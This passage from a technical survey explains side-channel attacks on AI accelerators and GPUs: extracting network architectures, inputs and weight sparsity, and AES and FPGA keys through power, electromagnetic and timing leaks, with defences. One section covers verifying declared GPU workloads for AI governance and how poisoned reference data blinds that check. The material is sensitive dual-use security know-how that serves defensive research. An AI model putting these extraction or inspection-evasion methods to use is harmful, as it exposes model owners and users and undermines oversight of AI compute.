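The victim's network has to run only once, but the attack takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a 28-layer network and about a month for the 242-layer one. At one trace per template, the 28-layer network needs around 155,000 template traces. The attacker must also know the software that runs on the device and be able to load other networks onto it. Someone who has bought a development board can do this easily, but a manufacturer could prevent it on a finished product.

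The 99.91% figure also excludes part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The trace shows that such a layer exists, but not where its second input comes from. For layers that add their inputs, the researchers found the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and checking when the signal became weaker. An attacker would have to tamper with the victim's network to do the same. The method did not work for layers that concatenate their inputs. For the accuracy test, the researchers assumed that the attacker had guessed all these connections correctly.

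### Recovering an architecture from another room

TPUXtract requires a probe at the chip. ModelSpy, an attack that Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, instead uses an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. The clocks and voltage regulators of a GPU constantly emit radio waves, whose strength varies with the GPU's memory accesses. Different layers access memory in different patterns, so a neural network trained by the attacker labels every moment of the antenna's recording with a type of layer and then estimates the layer's settings.

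The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer but has to do extensive profiling. Xiao and colleagues created 2,820 networks and used 2,560 of them for training. Labelling radio recordings is slow, so they recorded the radio signal for only 260 of these. For the other 2,300, they recorded memory activity with a profiling tool that runs on the attacker's own GPU and provides the labels automatically. The two signals are similar enough that training on memory activity prepares the attack's neural network for radio recordings. They repeated the process on five consumer GPUs, using 13,000 radio recordings and 115,000 memory recordings in total for training.

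On the remaining 260 networks, which were new to the attack, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments correctly from one metre away and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. Both figures are higher than an unprepared method would achieve. The 97.6% is a percentage of time, so long layers count for more than short ones, and the attack was less accurate on several short layer types.

A better measure is the number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers. This was 0.14 on average, or about one error for every seven layers, and 0.20 for the deep network ResNet-101. The researchers ran an older attack, designed for a sensor on the GPU's power cable, on the same recordings. It labelled 87.1% of moments correctly but made about one error for every two layers (0.49).

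Whether such errors matter depends on the attacker's aim. When Xiao and colleagues trained four reconstructed networks on the same images as the originals, all came within one percentage point of the original accuracy. An attacker who only wants a similar network could accept this result, but one who also wants to extract the weights probably couldn't, because a single wrong layer size would make them misidentify which weight the chip is using at a given moment.

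Performance also depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Moments labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Test on the GPU used for training, 1 m | 97.1% |
| Wall of wood, concrete or glass in between | about 96% |
| Wi-Fi router 1 m from the GPU | 88.4% |
| Distance of 5 m | 86.7% |
| GPU of a different generation from the one used for training | 70.5% |
| Training with the PyTorch software, test with TensorFlow | 66.9% |
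| Distance of 7 m | 42.3% |

The researchers give a working distance of up to six metres because of the results in the first, fourth and last rows. Walls have little effect, so a locked server room is not much protection if its outer wall is close to the machines. An attacker can largely overcome the difference between software libraries by training on both, which restored the accuracy to at least 95%. The researchers processed 64 to 784 images at a time. A service that handles one image at a time would finish each layer much sooner, which would probably make the attack harder. The researchers also recorded language models such as Llama and saw their layers in the signal, but didn't try to reconstruct them. The largest models are spread over many GPUs, whose signals would overlap.

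### Settings of the chip itself

An FPGA owner can also choose the accelerator's settings, which an attacker has to know before attacking the weights. In a dataflow accelerator, each layer has its own circuit, and all the layers work at the same time on different inputs. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) tried to recover two settings of such an accelerator, the degree of parallelism in each layer (1, 2, 4 or 8) and whether the numbers had 4 or 6 bits.

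The researchers recorded 800 traces for each of the eight combinations, using a sensor circuit on the same FPGA. An attacker might place such a circuit there when several customers share the chip. A simple classifier recovered the settings with more than 95% accuracy from one trace and almost without error from the average of four. The four traces had different inputs, which confirms that the signal depends mainly on the hardware, not the data. Conditions were fairly noisy because the accelerator was at full load and Linux was running on the processor next to it.

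This is still a much easier problem than the one TPUXtract solves. Eight combinations are only 3 bits, and the attacker already knew the network, the software that generated the accelerator and all eight options. The test traces also came from the same eight accelerators as the training traces. The experiment shows that the settings leak, but not that an attacker could identify an accelerator that isn't among the eight.

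### How far the accuracy figures carry

The four attacks report similar percentages for very different tasks:

| Attack | Possible answers | Was the target new? | Other work on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues | 5,528 per layer | Yes, but the attacker used the same device to build templates | None reported |
| Gupta and colleagues | Two or a few per setting | Yes, but made up of settings already profiled | Linux tasks |
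| Xiao and colleagues | Any sequence of known layer types | Yes, 260 new networks | None on the GPU |
| Lomet and colleagues | 8 in total | No | Linux tasks on the neighbouring processor |

TPUXtract and ModelSpy give the strongest evidence because they had to distinguish among the most possible answers and were tested on new networks. Both still fail on types of layer that the attacker didn't prepare for. For example, TPUXtract's standard list includes only filter counts that are powers of two, so the attacker would have to add templates to identify a layer with 24 filters.

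None of the four attacks faced a second network running on the same accelerator, although this is common when cloud customers share a chip. Kurian and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both suggest running unrelated work alongside the network as a defence, because its signal would mask the signals from the network's layers, but neither group measured how much protection this gives. Xiao and colleagues expect it to increase running time considerably, which a company would have to pay for on every request.

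### Reconstructing user inputs

An attacker often gets only one trace of a user input, which takes many more bits to describe than an architecture. A 28×28 image with 256 shades of grey can contain up to 6,272 bits, which a single trace is unlikely to reveal in full. But images of digits and recordings of speech use only a tiny fraction of the possible values, so an attacker who knows what such inputs usually look like needs far less information. Recognising which of ten digits an image shows takes only 3.3 bits.

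The attacks exploit this with a generative neural network. In profiling, the attacker runs many known inputs through an accelerator, records a trace of each and trains the network to turn traces back into inputs. During the attack, the network takes the victim's trace and produces the most plausible image or sound. Meyers (2026), in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, reports recovering images and audio from a single trace on FPGA accelerators, with a recognition accuracy of up to 96%. The attack also worked across devices and without knowledge of the weights, so the attacker wouldn't need the victim's own chip for profiling.

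The 96% is a best case, and it measures whether the reconstruction is recognisable, not whether it is exact. Its significance depends on the number of categories, which Meyers doesn't specify. Recognising the general category is a serious breach for some inputs, such as a scan where the presence of a tumour may be the whole secret, but it would be of little use for a password or a long text. A plausible image can also be wrong in its details, so the attacker can't treat a reconstruction as a faithful copy.

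These FPGA attacks rely on voltage sensors inside the chip. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs input images from the electromagnetic emission of Google's Edge TPU, after profiling. The Edge TPU is a commercial product, and devices of this type often process biometric data or medical images.

Whoever trains the network can influence how much it leaks. Meyers added a term to the training objective that made power consumption follow the network's output more closely, which improved output recovery by up to 33%. A malicious supplier could sell such a network, and it would run on unmodified hardware. Training with the opposite objective made input reconstruction about 66% less successful. Limiting the number of runs helps protect keys and weights, but it doesn't stop an attack that needs only one run.

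### Checking declared workloads

The type of work a GPU is doing is even easier to recognise than an architecture, and some researchers want to use this leak for inspections. International agreements on AI might, for example, prohibit a company from training large models on certain chips but allow it to run existing ones. Inspectors would need to check compliance without trusting the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the supply current of an Nvidia H200, a GPU for data centres. From five seconds of current, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for language models that weren't in its training data. The step in which the GPU updates the weights made training particularly recognisable.

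Kimpson (November 2026) tested a way to detect AI training without needing examples of it, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and the inspector records the GPU's supply current during that work. A statistical model fitted to those recordings then flags anything different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including five ways of disguising training, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training.

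Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although 47 began while an alarm was already active. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time and produced text for less than half an hour, so the false alarm rate on a busy GPU could be much higher. The experiment used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this check.

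The check also depends on honest recordings of the declared work, because its alarm threshold is set so that 5% of them would exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that determine the threshold, the threshold rose so much that the check completely missed one form of hidden training. The check raised no additional false alarms, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

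This use of the supply current conflicts with protecting secrets. An operator who hides the signal to keep attackers from learning about a model also hides the GPU's activity from the inspector. An inspector who records the current all day has the same kind of data that an attacker wants.

The conflict is more serious for some secrets than for others. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal that identifies AI work varies slowly, below about 20 kHz, and their classifier was almost as accurate when it kept only one sample in 256. Attacks on weights need much faster details, such as individual changes in a register. An operator could therefore smooth out the fast part of the current to protect the weights and still leave the inspector enough signal to identify AI work. The architecture would be harder to protect this way, because ModelSpy identifies the layers from recordings reduced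 to only 10,000 readings per second. ModelSpy measures radio waves, not the supply current, but the same memory activity probably affects both.

Some defences are compatible with inspections. A metal enclosure that blocks radio waves would stop an antenna in the next room without affecting an inspector's probe on the supply cable. Running unrelated work to hide the layers would conflict with at least Kimpson's check, which was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU did undeclared non-AI work. The operator would have to declare the unrelated work and let the inspector record it, but more varied work hides the layers better and is harder to record in full.

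## Secrets leaked through execution time

An attacker can time a chip without a probe or antenna, sometimes over a network. Each run gives only one number, so the attack needs either many runs or a secret that changes the running time substantially. Recovering a cryptographic key from a GPU took about a million timed encryptions, but one timed multiplication can reveal whether a neural network stopped early.

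### Why running time depends on data

Accelerators leak secrets through execution time mostly because designers built them to avoid unnecessary work. Some chips merge memory requests, skip zeros, or switch off idle units, which then take time to power back on.

Caches keep recently used data close to the processor, so a program that shares a cache with a victim can time its own reads to learn which data the victim has just used. Mohammadi and colleagues cite two attacks on ordinary processors, Deep Cache and Cache Telepathy, that recovered the structure of image-recognition networks by checking which parts of a shared math library the victim had run.

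When a chip saves time by avoiding work, the time saved can reveal a secret only if the secret affects how much work the chip avoids. Merged memory requests can therefore expose the key behind a cipher's table lookups but not the weights in an ordinary matrix multiplication.

### Recovering an AES key from a GPU

*A complete key recovery timing attack on a GPU* (Jiang, Fei and Kaeli, 2016) uses execution time to recover a full AES-128 key. *RCoal* (Kadam, Zhang and Jog, 2018) describes the attack step by step and reports the resources it needs. The attacker sends texts to a server that encrypts them on a GPU, then receives the encrypted texts and records how long each encryption took.

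AES-128 works in ten rounds, each with its own 16-byte key. The attack targets the last round, because anyone who knows that round's key can calculate the original one. For each byte, the chip looks up an entry in a table $T$ and combines it with a key byte by XOR:

$$c_j = T[t_i] \oplus k_j$$

Here $c_j$ is a byte of the encrypted text, $k_j$ is the key byte and $t_i$ is the position in the table. The attacker knows $c_j$ and can reverse the step for any guess of $k_j$ to find the position the chip must have read:

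$$t_i = T^{-1}[c_j \oplus k_j]$$

The table has 256 entries, and each block of memory holds 16 neighbouring entries. Suppose the key byte is 0 and two threads read entries 0 and 1. The table returns 99 and 124, which become the encrypted bytes. Both entries are in the same block, so the GPU merges the two requests into one. An attacker who wrongly guesses that the key byte is 1 works back from 99 and 124 to entries 171 and 19, which are in different blocks, and so predicts two requests.

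In the real attack, the 32 threads of a warp each encrypt 16 bytes of text and read the table together. They touch about 14 of the table's 16 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.1. As in correlation power analysis, the attacker ranks the 256 guesses for each key byte by how well the predicted numbers of merged requests correlate with the measured times. The attacker can use the same timings for all 16 key bytes.

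The attack needed about one million clean timings, which took 30 minutes to collect. One encryption makes 16 table lookups in each of ten rounds, so the attacker predicts one lookup out of 160. If the running time depended only on the total number of requests, the correlation would be about $1/\sqrt{160}$, or 0.08, and Mangard's estimate would give roughly 4,400 timings. A million timings correspond to a correlation of about 0.005, so most of the variation in the measured time probably came from sources other than the lookups.

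Kadam and colleagues repeated the attack in a simulator without this noise and gave the attacker the duration of the last round alone. In these conditions, 100 encryptions were enough.

### Longer texts, newer GPUs and coarser clocks

A text longer than 512 bytes occupies several warps, and the warp with the most requests largely determines the running time. The attacker therefore predicts the highest request count of any warp. In a later simulation, reported in *BCoal* by Kadam, Zhang and Jog, the attack needed 1,000 encryptions for two warps, ten times as many as for one.

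With 32 warps, this version of the attack gets very little information. A given warp has about a 7% chance of touching all 16 blocks, so at least one of the 32 does in about 91% of encryptions. The predicted maximum is therefore 16 for almost every text and every guess. An attacker who chooses the texts can avoid this by sending short ones, unless the server combines them with other customers' data.

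Newer GPUs fetch smaller pieces of memory. *Trident* (Ahn, Jin and colleagues, 2021) found that this makes the earlier correlation attacks infeasible, but its attack recovered the full key on a modern GPU by also exploiting cache collisions. A collision happens when two lookups need the same block and it is already in the cache for the second.

A coarse clock makes each timing less precise, but the attacker can average out the error. Suppose a run takes 4.3 microseconds and the clock ticks once per microsecond. If the run starts at a random moment between ticks, the clock measures 4 microseconds in 70% of runs and 5 in the other 30%, so the average is still 4.3. Rounding adds a variance of at most $q^2/4$, where $q$ is the length of a tick. For a weak signal, the number of timings therefore grows by a factor of at most

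$$1 + \frac{q^2}{4\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the timings without rounding. A tick as long as $\sigma$ adds at most 25% to the number of timings, while one ten times as long can multiply it by 26.

### THOR: finding which weights are zero

Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) is a matrix multiplication unit in recent Xeon server processors. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that it runs faster when its operands contain zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with only zeros. They suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros.

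This attack differs from an earlier one, Hertzbleed, in which data affect power consumption and the processor changes its clock speed in response. The timing difference that Dizani and colleagues measured remained when they fixed the clock speed.

The victim was a network with a single layer and 64 weights. The attacker, an ordinary user of the same server, sent inputs through the network's normal interface and timed the responses. A non-zero input slows the multiplication only if its weight is also non-zero, because a zero weight gives a zero product whatever the input.

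The attacker times a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then times the opposite pattern. If the two times differ by more than a threshold, the attacker records whether each input in the slower pattern was zero or non-zero. After many rounds, the recorded inputs at positions with non-zero weights are non-zero clearly more often than zero, while the two counts are about equal at positions with zero weights.

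The attack classified 60% of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all 64 after 50 minutes. Guessing would give 50% if half the weights were zero, so the first five minutes revealed very little. Slow progress is unsurprising because one position out of 64 accounts for only about 240 of the 54,005 cycles. Dizani and colleagues report the duration of the attack but not the number of timed runs, so it is hard to compare their result with attacks measured in traces.

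The attack recovers only whether each weight is zero, which is one bit per weight. If the weights have 8 bits, the attacker learns at most 64 of the layer's 512 bits, and every non-zero weight still has 255 possible values. Dizani and colleagues suggest that the pattern of zeros could help an attacker design inputs that mislead the network. It would also tell someone planning a power attack which weights to ignore.

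Attacking a real network is much harder than attacking one layer, because the attacker chooses only the first layer's inputs and the response time includes every layer. The zeros had a clearly measurable effect only when the AMX unit had been idle beforehand, so a busy server would probably leak less.

### GATEBLEED: finding out when a unit was idle

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed on the same processor model that the idle state of AMX itself leaks information. AMX switches off in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods. These stages don't depend on the values being multiplied, so the attack reveals whether a program has recently used the unit, but not the weights.

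Whether a program has recently used the AMX unit is a secret if its use of the unit depends on private data. Some networks stop after an early layer when they are already confident of the answer, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their subnetworks for each input. An attacker running a program on the same processor core can let the victim process an input and then time a single AMX multiplication. A slow multiplication means that the victim hasn't used the unit for a while.

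Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a small image-recognition network with an early exit. They made the short and long paths take essentially the same time, so timing the victim directly would have revealed nothing. In 99.72% of 20,000 trials, the attacker's multiplication still revealed which path the network had taken.

Execution time can also reveal which of two experts a model used. In tests of this attack, one expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The attack made no errors when the experts differed by at least eight layers, was right 82% of the time when they differed by four, and was no better than guessing when they differed by two. A model whose experts are all the same size would therefore resist this version of the attack.

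The third secret was whether a given input had been part of the training data, which matters if the data are medical records or copyrighted books. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so they stop early more often on those examples. With a 24-layer network that could stop after layer 12, the attack was right in 81% of cases. It found 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

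The attack detected the network's early exits from timing without error. It misclassified training examples that didn't stop early and new examples that did, so timing the same input again wouldn't correct these mistakes.

The long wake-up time also makes attacks over a network practical. Kalyanapu and colleagues combined it with Spectre, a flaw in processors that lets an attacker make existing code briefly process data it shouldn't touch. The code wakes the AMX unit only if a secret bit is 1, and the attacker times the response. Network delays had a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles. With that much noise, a difference of 20,000 cycles requires about 260 timings per bit by Mangard's estimate, and the experiments used 500 to 1,000.

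An older unit in the same processors, AVX-512, takes only about 150 cycles to wake. By the same calculation, an attack using it would need more than four million timings per bit, and in the experiment 1,000 timings revealed nothing. The AMX attack leaked one bit every 15 seconds, so leaking a 128-bit key would take 32 minutes. It works only if the server runs code with a suitable Spectre flaw.

### Defences that add noise

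RCoal, the defence that Kadam and colleagues proposed against the GPU attack, splits the 32 threads of a warp into groups and merges requests only within each group. Fixed groups don't protect for long, because an attacker who works out the number of groups can calculate the number of requests as before. RCoal therefore assigns threads to groups at random. The attacker can simulate the random assignment but doesn't know the actual one, so the predictions match the measured times less closely. The table shows the calculated effect for groups of equal size.

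| Groups per warp | Correlation, relative to normal merging | Timings needed, relative to normal merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal merging) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 24 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 115 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 961 |
| 32 (no merging) | 0 | No number is enough |

Kadam and colleagues measured a slowdown of 5% to 28% for the settings that multiply the number of timings an attack needs by 24 to 961. With 16 groups, the attack would take around a billion timings, or 20 days at the original speed. The running time still depends on the key, so an owner who keeps the same key for months isn't safe. Only the last setting removes this dependence, and it slowed the encryption of long texts by up to 178%.

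Even these results were for a GPU with its caches switched off. In *BCoal*, Kadam and colleagues switched on the caches and the registers that combine repeated requests for the same block. Splitting a warp into groups creates such requests, but the registers merged them again, and the simulated attack recovered a key byte even with 32 groups. Leaving the caches off would avoid this, but with 32 groups the GPU then took up to 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GPU with caches.

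Random delays, which Dizani and colleagues suggest as a defense against THOR, also only add noise. A delay whose standard deviation is ten times that of the existing noise makes the attacker collect about 100 times as many timings. For the network that Kalyanapu and colleagues used, this would add only about a quarter of a millisecond to the average response. But the delay wouldn't affect an attacker on the same core, who times their own multiplication instead of the response.

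A coarser clock does even less. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that suppressing the AMX signal would take a clock with 10-microsecond ticks, while web browsers use 5-microsecond ticks. An attacker could defeat either clock by averaging repeated timings. The network noise in their experiment was equivalent to about 15 microseconds, so by the formula above a 10-microsecond clock would add at most 11% to the number of timings the attack needs.

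### Defences that remove the dependence

BCoal, the successor to RCoal, makes the number of requests constant instead of random. An AES lookup never needs more than 16 blocks, so if it needs only 14, the GPU requests two extra ones. When the researchers picked the extra blocks from all the memory the program used, the caches treated them differently from the real ones, and the attack still recovered a key byte. Picking them from the same table as the real ones fixed this. BCoal increased running time by 5% to 15% with the caches on.

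The simulated attacks on BCoal used only 100 encryptions for short texts and 1,000 for longer ones. With 100 encryptions, chance correlations are around 0.1, so the test could easily miss a remaining correlation of 0.05, which an attacker could exploit with about 11,000 timings. Kadam and colleagues also support the design with a theoretical analysis, but a test on a real GPU with a million timings would be more convincing.

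Constant-time code prevents timing leaks by doing the same work whatever the secret is. A bitsliced version of AES, for example, replaces the lookup table with logical operations on individual bits, so no memory address depends on the key. This protects only against timing attacks. *How Does Strict Parallelism Affect Security?* (Gao, Zhou and Cheng, 2018) describes recovering the key of a bitsliced AES on a GPU through other side-channel measurements.

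Constant-time code can make neural networks much slower. A mixture-of-experts model that normally uses 2 of its 16 experts would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that this could take up to eight times as long. Preventing the AMX unit from saving time on zeros would add much less time. Based on the cycle counts in *THOR*, a multiplication with half zeros would take about 17.5% longer.

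The idle-time leak disappears if the unit always stays in the same state. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the cost of four states:

| State of the AMX unit | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| First power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Second power-saving stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always in the deepest stage | None | 35% |

The choice also affects the leak that THOR exploits. Zeros have a measurable effect mainly when the unit is cold, so keeping it in the deepest stage would stop GATEBLEED but probably help THOR. Keeping it fully on works against both, and Dizani and colleagues measured a similar increase in power use, of 2.6% to 12.3%. But it doesn't hide an early exit from a remote user, because a network that runs fewer layers still finishes sooner.

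Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer an option with lower overhead, in which the operating system resets the unit whenever the processor switches between programs. The overhead is below 2% at fewer than ten switches per second, but at 1,000 per second it reaches 11.6% in power and 30% in running time. The reset prevents one program from learning about another through the unit's state, but it doesn't protect against a remote user who times responses.

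Lenovo, which made the server, released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the variants of GATEBLEED with the longest delays. THOR still worked after the update.

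## Cryptographic keys leaked through power and electromagnetic emissions

Researchers have recovered AES keys from GPUs using about a million timed encryptions, or as few as 600 electromagnetic traces. In both cases the encryption ran on the GPU's ordinary cores, whereas current accelerators keep their most important keys in separate circuits.

### What the keys protect

Companies often run their models on someone else's computers. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to let them do so without trusting the operator. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU proves to the customer that it is a genuine chip running approved firmware, a step called attestation.

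Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU creates and uses its cryptographic keys. The manufacturer burns a unique device identity key into each chip, where only one security processor can read it. At start-up, the chip combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the reports that customers check. The GPU and its driver then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it, 32 of which protect bulk data transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

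Accelerators on FPGAs depend on another key, which decrypts the chip's configuration file. Owners may also encrypt the file that stores a model's weights.

| Key | How long it stays the same | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Life of the chip | Pass off another machine as this GPU |
| Attestation key | Until the firmware changes | Sign false reports about the GPU |
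| Session keys | One session | Read data on its way to and from the GPU |
| FPGA configuration key | Until the owner replaces it | Copy the accelerator's design |
| Key for a stored model | As long as the owner keeps the encrypted file | Decrypt the whole model |

Newer chips encrypt more data, which gives attackers more keys to look for. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. The newer chip uses these additional keys almost constantly.

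Nvidia also signs the GPU's firmware, but the GPU needs only the public key to check the signature. The private key never enters the GPU, so no measurement of the GPU can reveal it.

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion secret bits. If its owner encrypts it with AES-128, an attacker who has copied the encrypted file needs only the 128-bit key, and the number of power or electromagnetic traces needed to recover that key doesn't depend on the size of the model.

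### Recovering an AES key byte by byte

AES XORs each byte of the text with one byte of the key and replaces the result with an entry from its S-box. It mixes the bytes with one another only after this step, so each S-box output depends on a single key byte, and an attacker can test each key byte separately.

Suppose the first key byte is 43, and the first bytes of two texts are 50 and 67. XORing the key byte with each gives 25 and 104, which the S-box replaces with 212 and 69. Their Hamming weights are 4 and 3, so the chip should draw slightly less power for the second text. An attacker who guesses 42 gets S-box outputs of 173 and 249, with Hamming weights of 5 and 6, and so expects slightly more power for the second text. Over thousands of texts, only 43 of these two guesses gives predictions that follow the measured power.

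Guessing the 16 key bytes one at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every possible key takes $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all.

Doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits squares the work of trying every key but only doubles the work of an attack that uses power or electromagnetic traces. AES-256 uses the first half of its key in the first round and the second half in the next. An attacker who has recovered the first half can calculate what enters the second round and repeat the attack there, for 8,192 guesses in total.

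An attacker who sees only the encrypted text can instead work backwards from it to the last round, as in the timing attack on GPUs. Either way, they need all 16 key bytes, so the byte that leaks least determines the number of traces.

### AES programs on GPU cores

Luo and colleagues published the first known power attack on a GPU in 2015. According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), parallelism made the attack harder because the threads of a warp run at once, which makes the power signal noisy, and the GPU's multiprocessors encrypt independently, so their signals don't line up. The researchers modeled the GPU's power consumption as a function of the last round's key, removed outside sources of noise and collected more traces. For each key byte, the correct guess out of 256 then correlated strongly with the measured power. The attack used 160,000 traces, according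 to Wang and Oswald's *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

Luo and colleagues also needed more traces when the blocks that the GPU encrypted together differed more from one another. If 32 threads encrypt the same block, their signals rise and fall together, and the variance of the total is $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times that of one thread, compared with 32 times for unrelated blocks. Where most of the noise comes from elsewhere on the chip, unrelated blocks would therefore require about 32 times as many traces as identical ones. A researcher can choose identical blocks, but a server that encrypts customers' data normally processes different ones.

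*Electro-magnetic Analysis of GPU-based AES Implementation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the first attack on a GPU to use electromagnetic traces, and a new model of how parallel threads leak at the same moment. Wang and Oswald list 11,000 traces for the group's attack that year. *Cache-Collision Attacks on GPU-Based AES Implementation with Electro-Magnetic Leakages* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) then reduced the number to 5,000 by using the fact that several threads may look up the same part of the AES table at once.

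With only 600 traces, some correct bytes no longer came first, but a program could still find the key by testing the likeliest combinations.

The table compares these counts with the count for an attack on a small microcontroller, from *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018). The last column shows the correlation at which Mangard's estimate would give the same number of traces.

| Target | Signal | Traces | Equivalent correlation |
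|---|---|---|---|
| AES on a microcontroller | Power | 200 | 0.36 |
| AES on a GPU, Luo and colleagues | Power | 160,000 | 0.013 |
| AES on a GPU, first electromagnetic attack | Electromagnetic | 11,000 | 0.050 |
| AES on a GPU, with cache collisions | Electromagnetic | 5,000 | 0.074 |

The GPU needed 25 to 800 times as many traces as the microcontroller, so parallelism helps the defender. But 160,000 traces is still practical to collect, and the later attacks needed far fewer. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the electromagnetic signal, because the leakage model changed too.

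A bitsliced AES, which avoids table lookups, still leaked its key through electromagnetic traces, and extracting it took less effort than Gao and colleagues had expected. They combined the leakage from many bits and threads instead of treating all but one as noise.

More recent research on AES keys in GPUs has focused on timing attacks, such as Trident, which *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reviews. There appears to be no published power or electromagnetic attack that recovers a key from the security processors or encryption engines of a current GPU or TPU.

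### Keys for FPGA configurations

The nearest published evidence comes from FPGAs. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a file on a separate memory chip. Anyone who copies that file can clone the accelerator or add a hidden backdoor to it. Manufacturers therefore let owners encrypt the file, and a dedicated circuit in the FPGA decrypts it at every start with a key stored inside the chip.

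Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues (2011), in *On the Vulnerability of FPGA Bitstream Encryption against Power Analysis Attacks*, broke the bitstream encryption of the Virtex-II Pro, a widely used Xilinx FPGA, by measuring its power consumption during a single start-up. One recording was enough because it contains many decryptions with the same key. The Virtex-II Pro uses triple DES, which works on 8-byte blocks, so a one-megabyte configuration file, for example, gives the attacker 125,000 observations of that key. Limiting how often the device could start would therefore not have prevented the attack.

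In *On the Portability of Side-Channel Attacks*, the same group (Moradi, Kasper and Paar, 2011) report that "moderate effort" was enough to break the encryption completely on three newer Xilinx families, the Virtex 4, Virtex 5 and Spartan 6. They stress that this took much more than the textbook attack on one 8-bit S-box at a time, so the byte-by-byte calculation above is a best case for an attacker facing a real hardware circuit.

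*The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a design flaw that lets an attacker break the encryption of the later Xilinx 7-Series at low cost without using side channels. Side-channel attacks on such chips require sophisticated equipment and considerable expertise.

### From GPU programs to dedicated key hardware

Attacks on GPU programs don't transfer directly to the encryption engines in a chip such as the H100. Some of the differences help the attacker and others help the defender.

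A dedicated engine usually has its S-boxes built into the circuit, so it makes no table lookups for a cache-collision attack to exploit. It can also process all 16 bytes of a block at once. If an attacker targets one byte, the other 15 add noise with 15 times its variance, so the SNR can't exceed 1/15. That limits the correlation to 0.25, which requires about 430 traces by Mangard's estimate, even if the rest of the chip added no noise. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts for other work while it encrypts, so the real number would be much larger. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs also tend to emit stronger signals than ordinary processors, but most of that signal is unrelated to the key.

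The attacker would, however, have plenty of encryptions to observe. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured encrypted transfers between a processor and an Nvidia B200 at about 10 gigabytes, or 625 million AES blocks, per second. At that rate, 1.5 million blocks pass in under 3 milliseconds, so an owner would have to replace session keys extremely often to keep the attacker from collecting enough data. The main difficulty is separating the blocks' signals, because the blocks follow one another so quickly.

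The chips' use of AES-GCM is another obstacle, because it encrypts a counter and XORs the result with the data instead of encrypting the data directly. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver decrypts data from the GPU in pieces of about 517 kilobytes, or 32,000 blocks. Within one piece, only the last two of the cipher's 16 input bytes change. For the other 14 key bytes, any guess gives the same prediction for every block, so the attacker has no variation to correlate with the power measurements. An attacker can get around this by following the changes into later rounds, or by attacking the cipher's output if they know the data, as when the customer loads a public model. Both take more work than the basic attack.

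The CPU and GPU encrypt and decrypt this traffic with the same session keys, so an attacker can target whichever chip leaks more.

A designer can add protection to a dedicated circuit. In *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011) combined several countermeasures on an FPGA, which increased the number of traces an attack needed from 10,000 to 1.5 million. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Nvidia's engines have any such protection. Gu and colleagues had to infer even the basic functions of the H100's security processors from patents and from messages between the driver and the GPU.

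Owners also cannot rely on newer manufacturing to reduce the leakage. *Electromagnetic Side-channel Attack against 28-nm FPGA Device* (2012) compared AES circuits on two generations of FPGA, and attacking the newer one took fewer traces. The comparison covered only two boards, which also differed from each other, so it provides little evidence about today's chips, but it does show that smaller transistors are not always safer.

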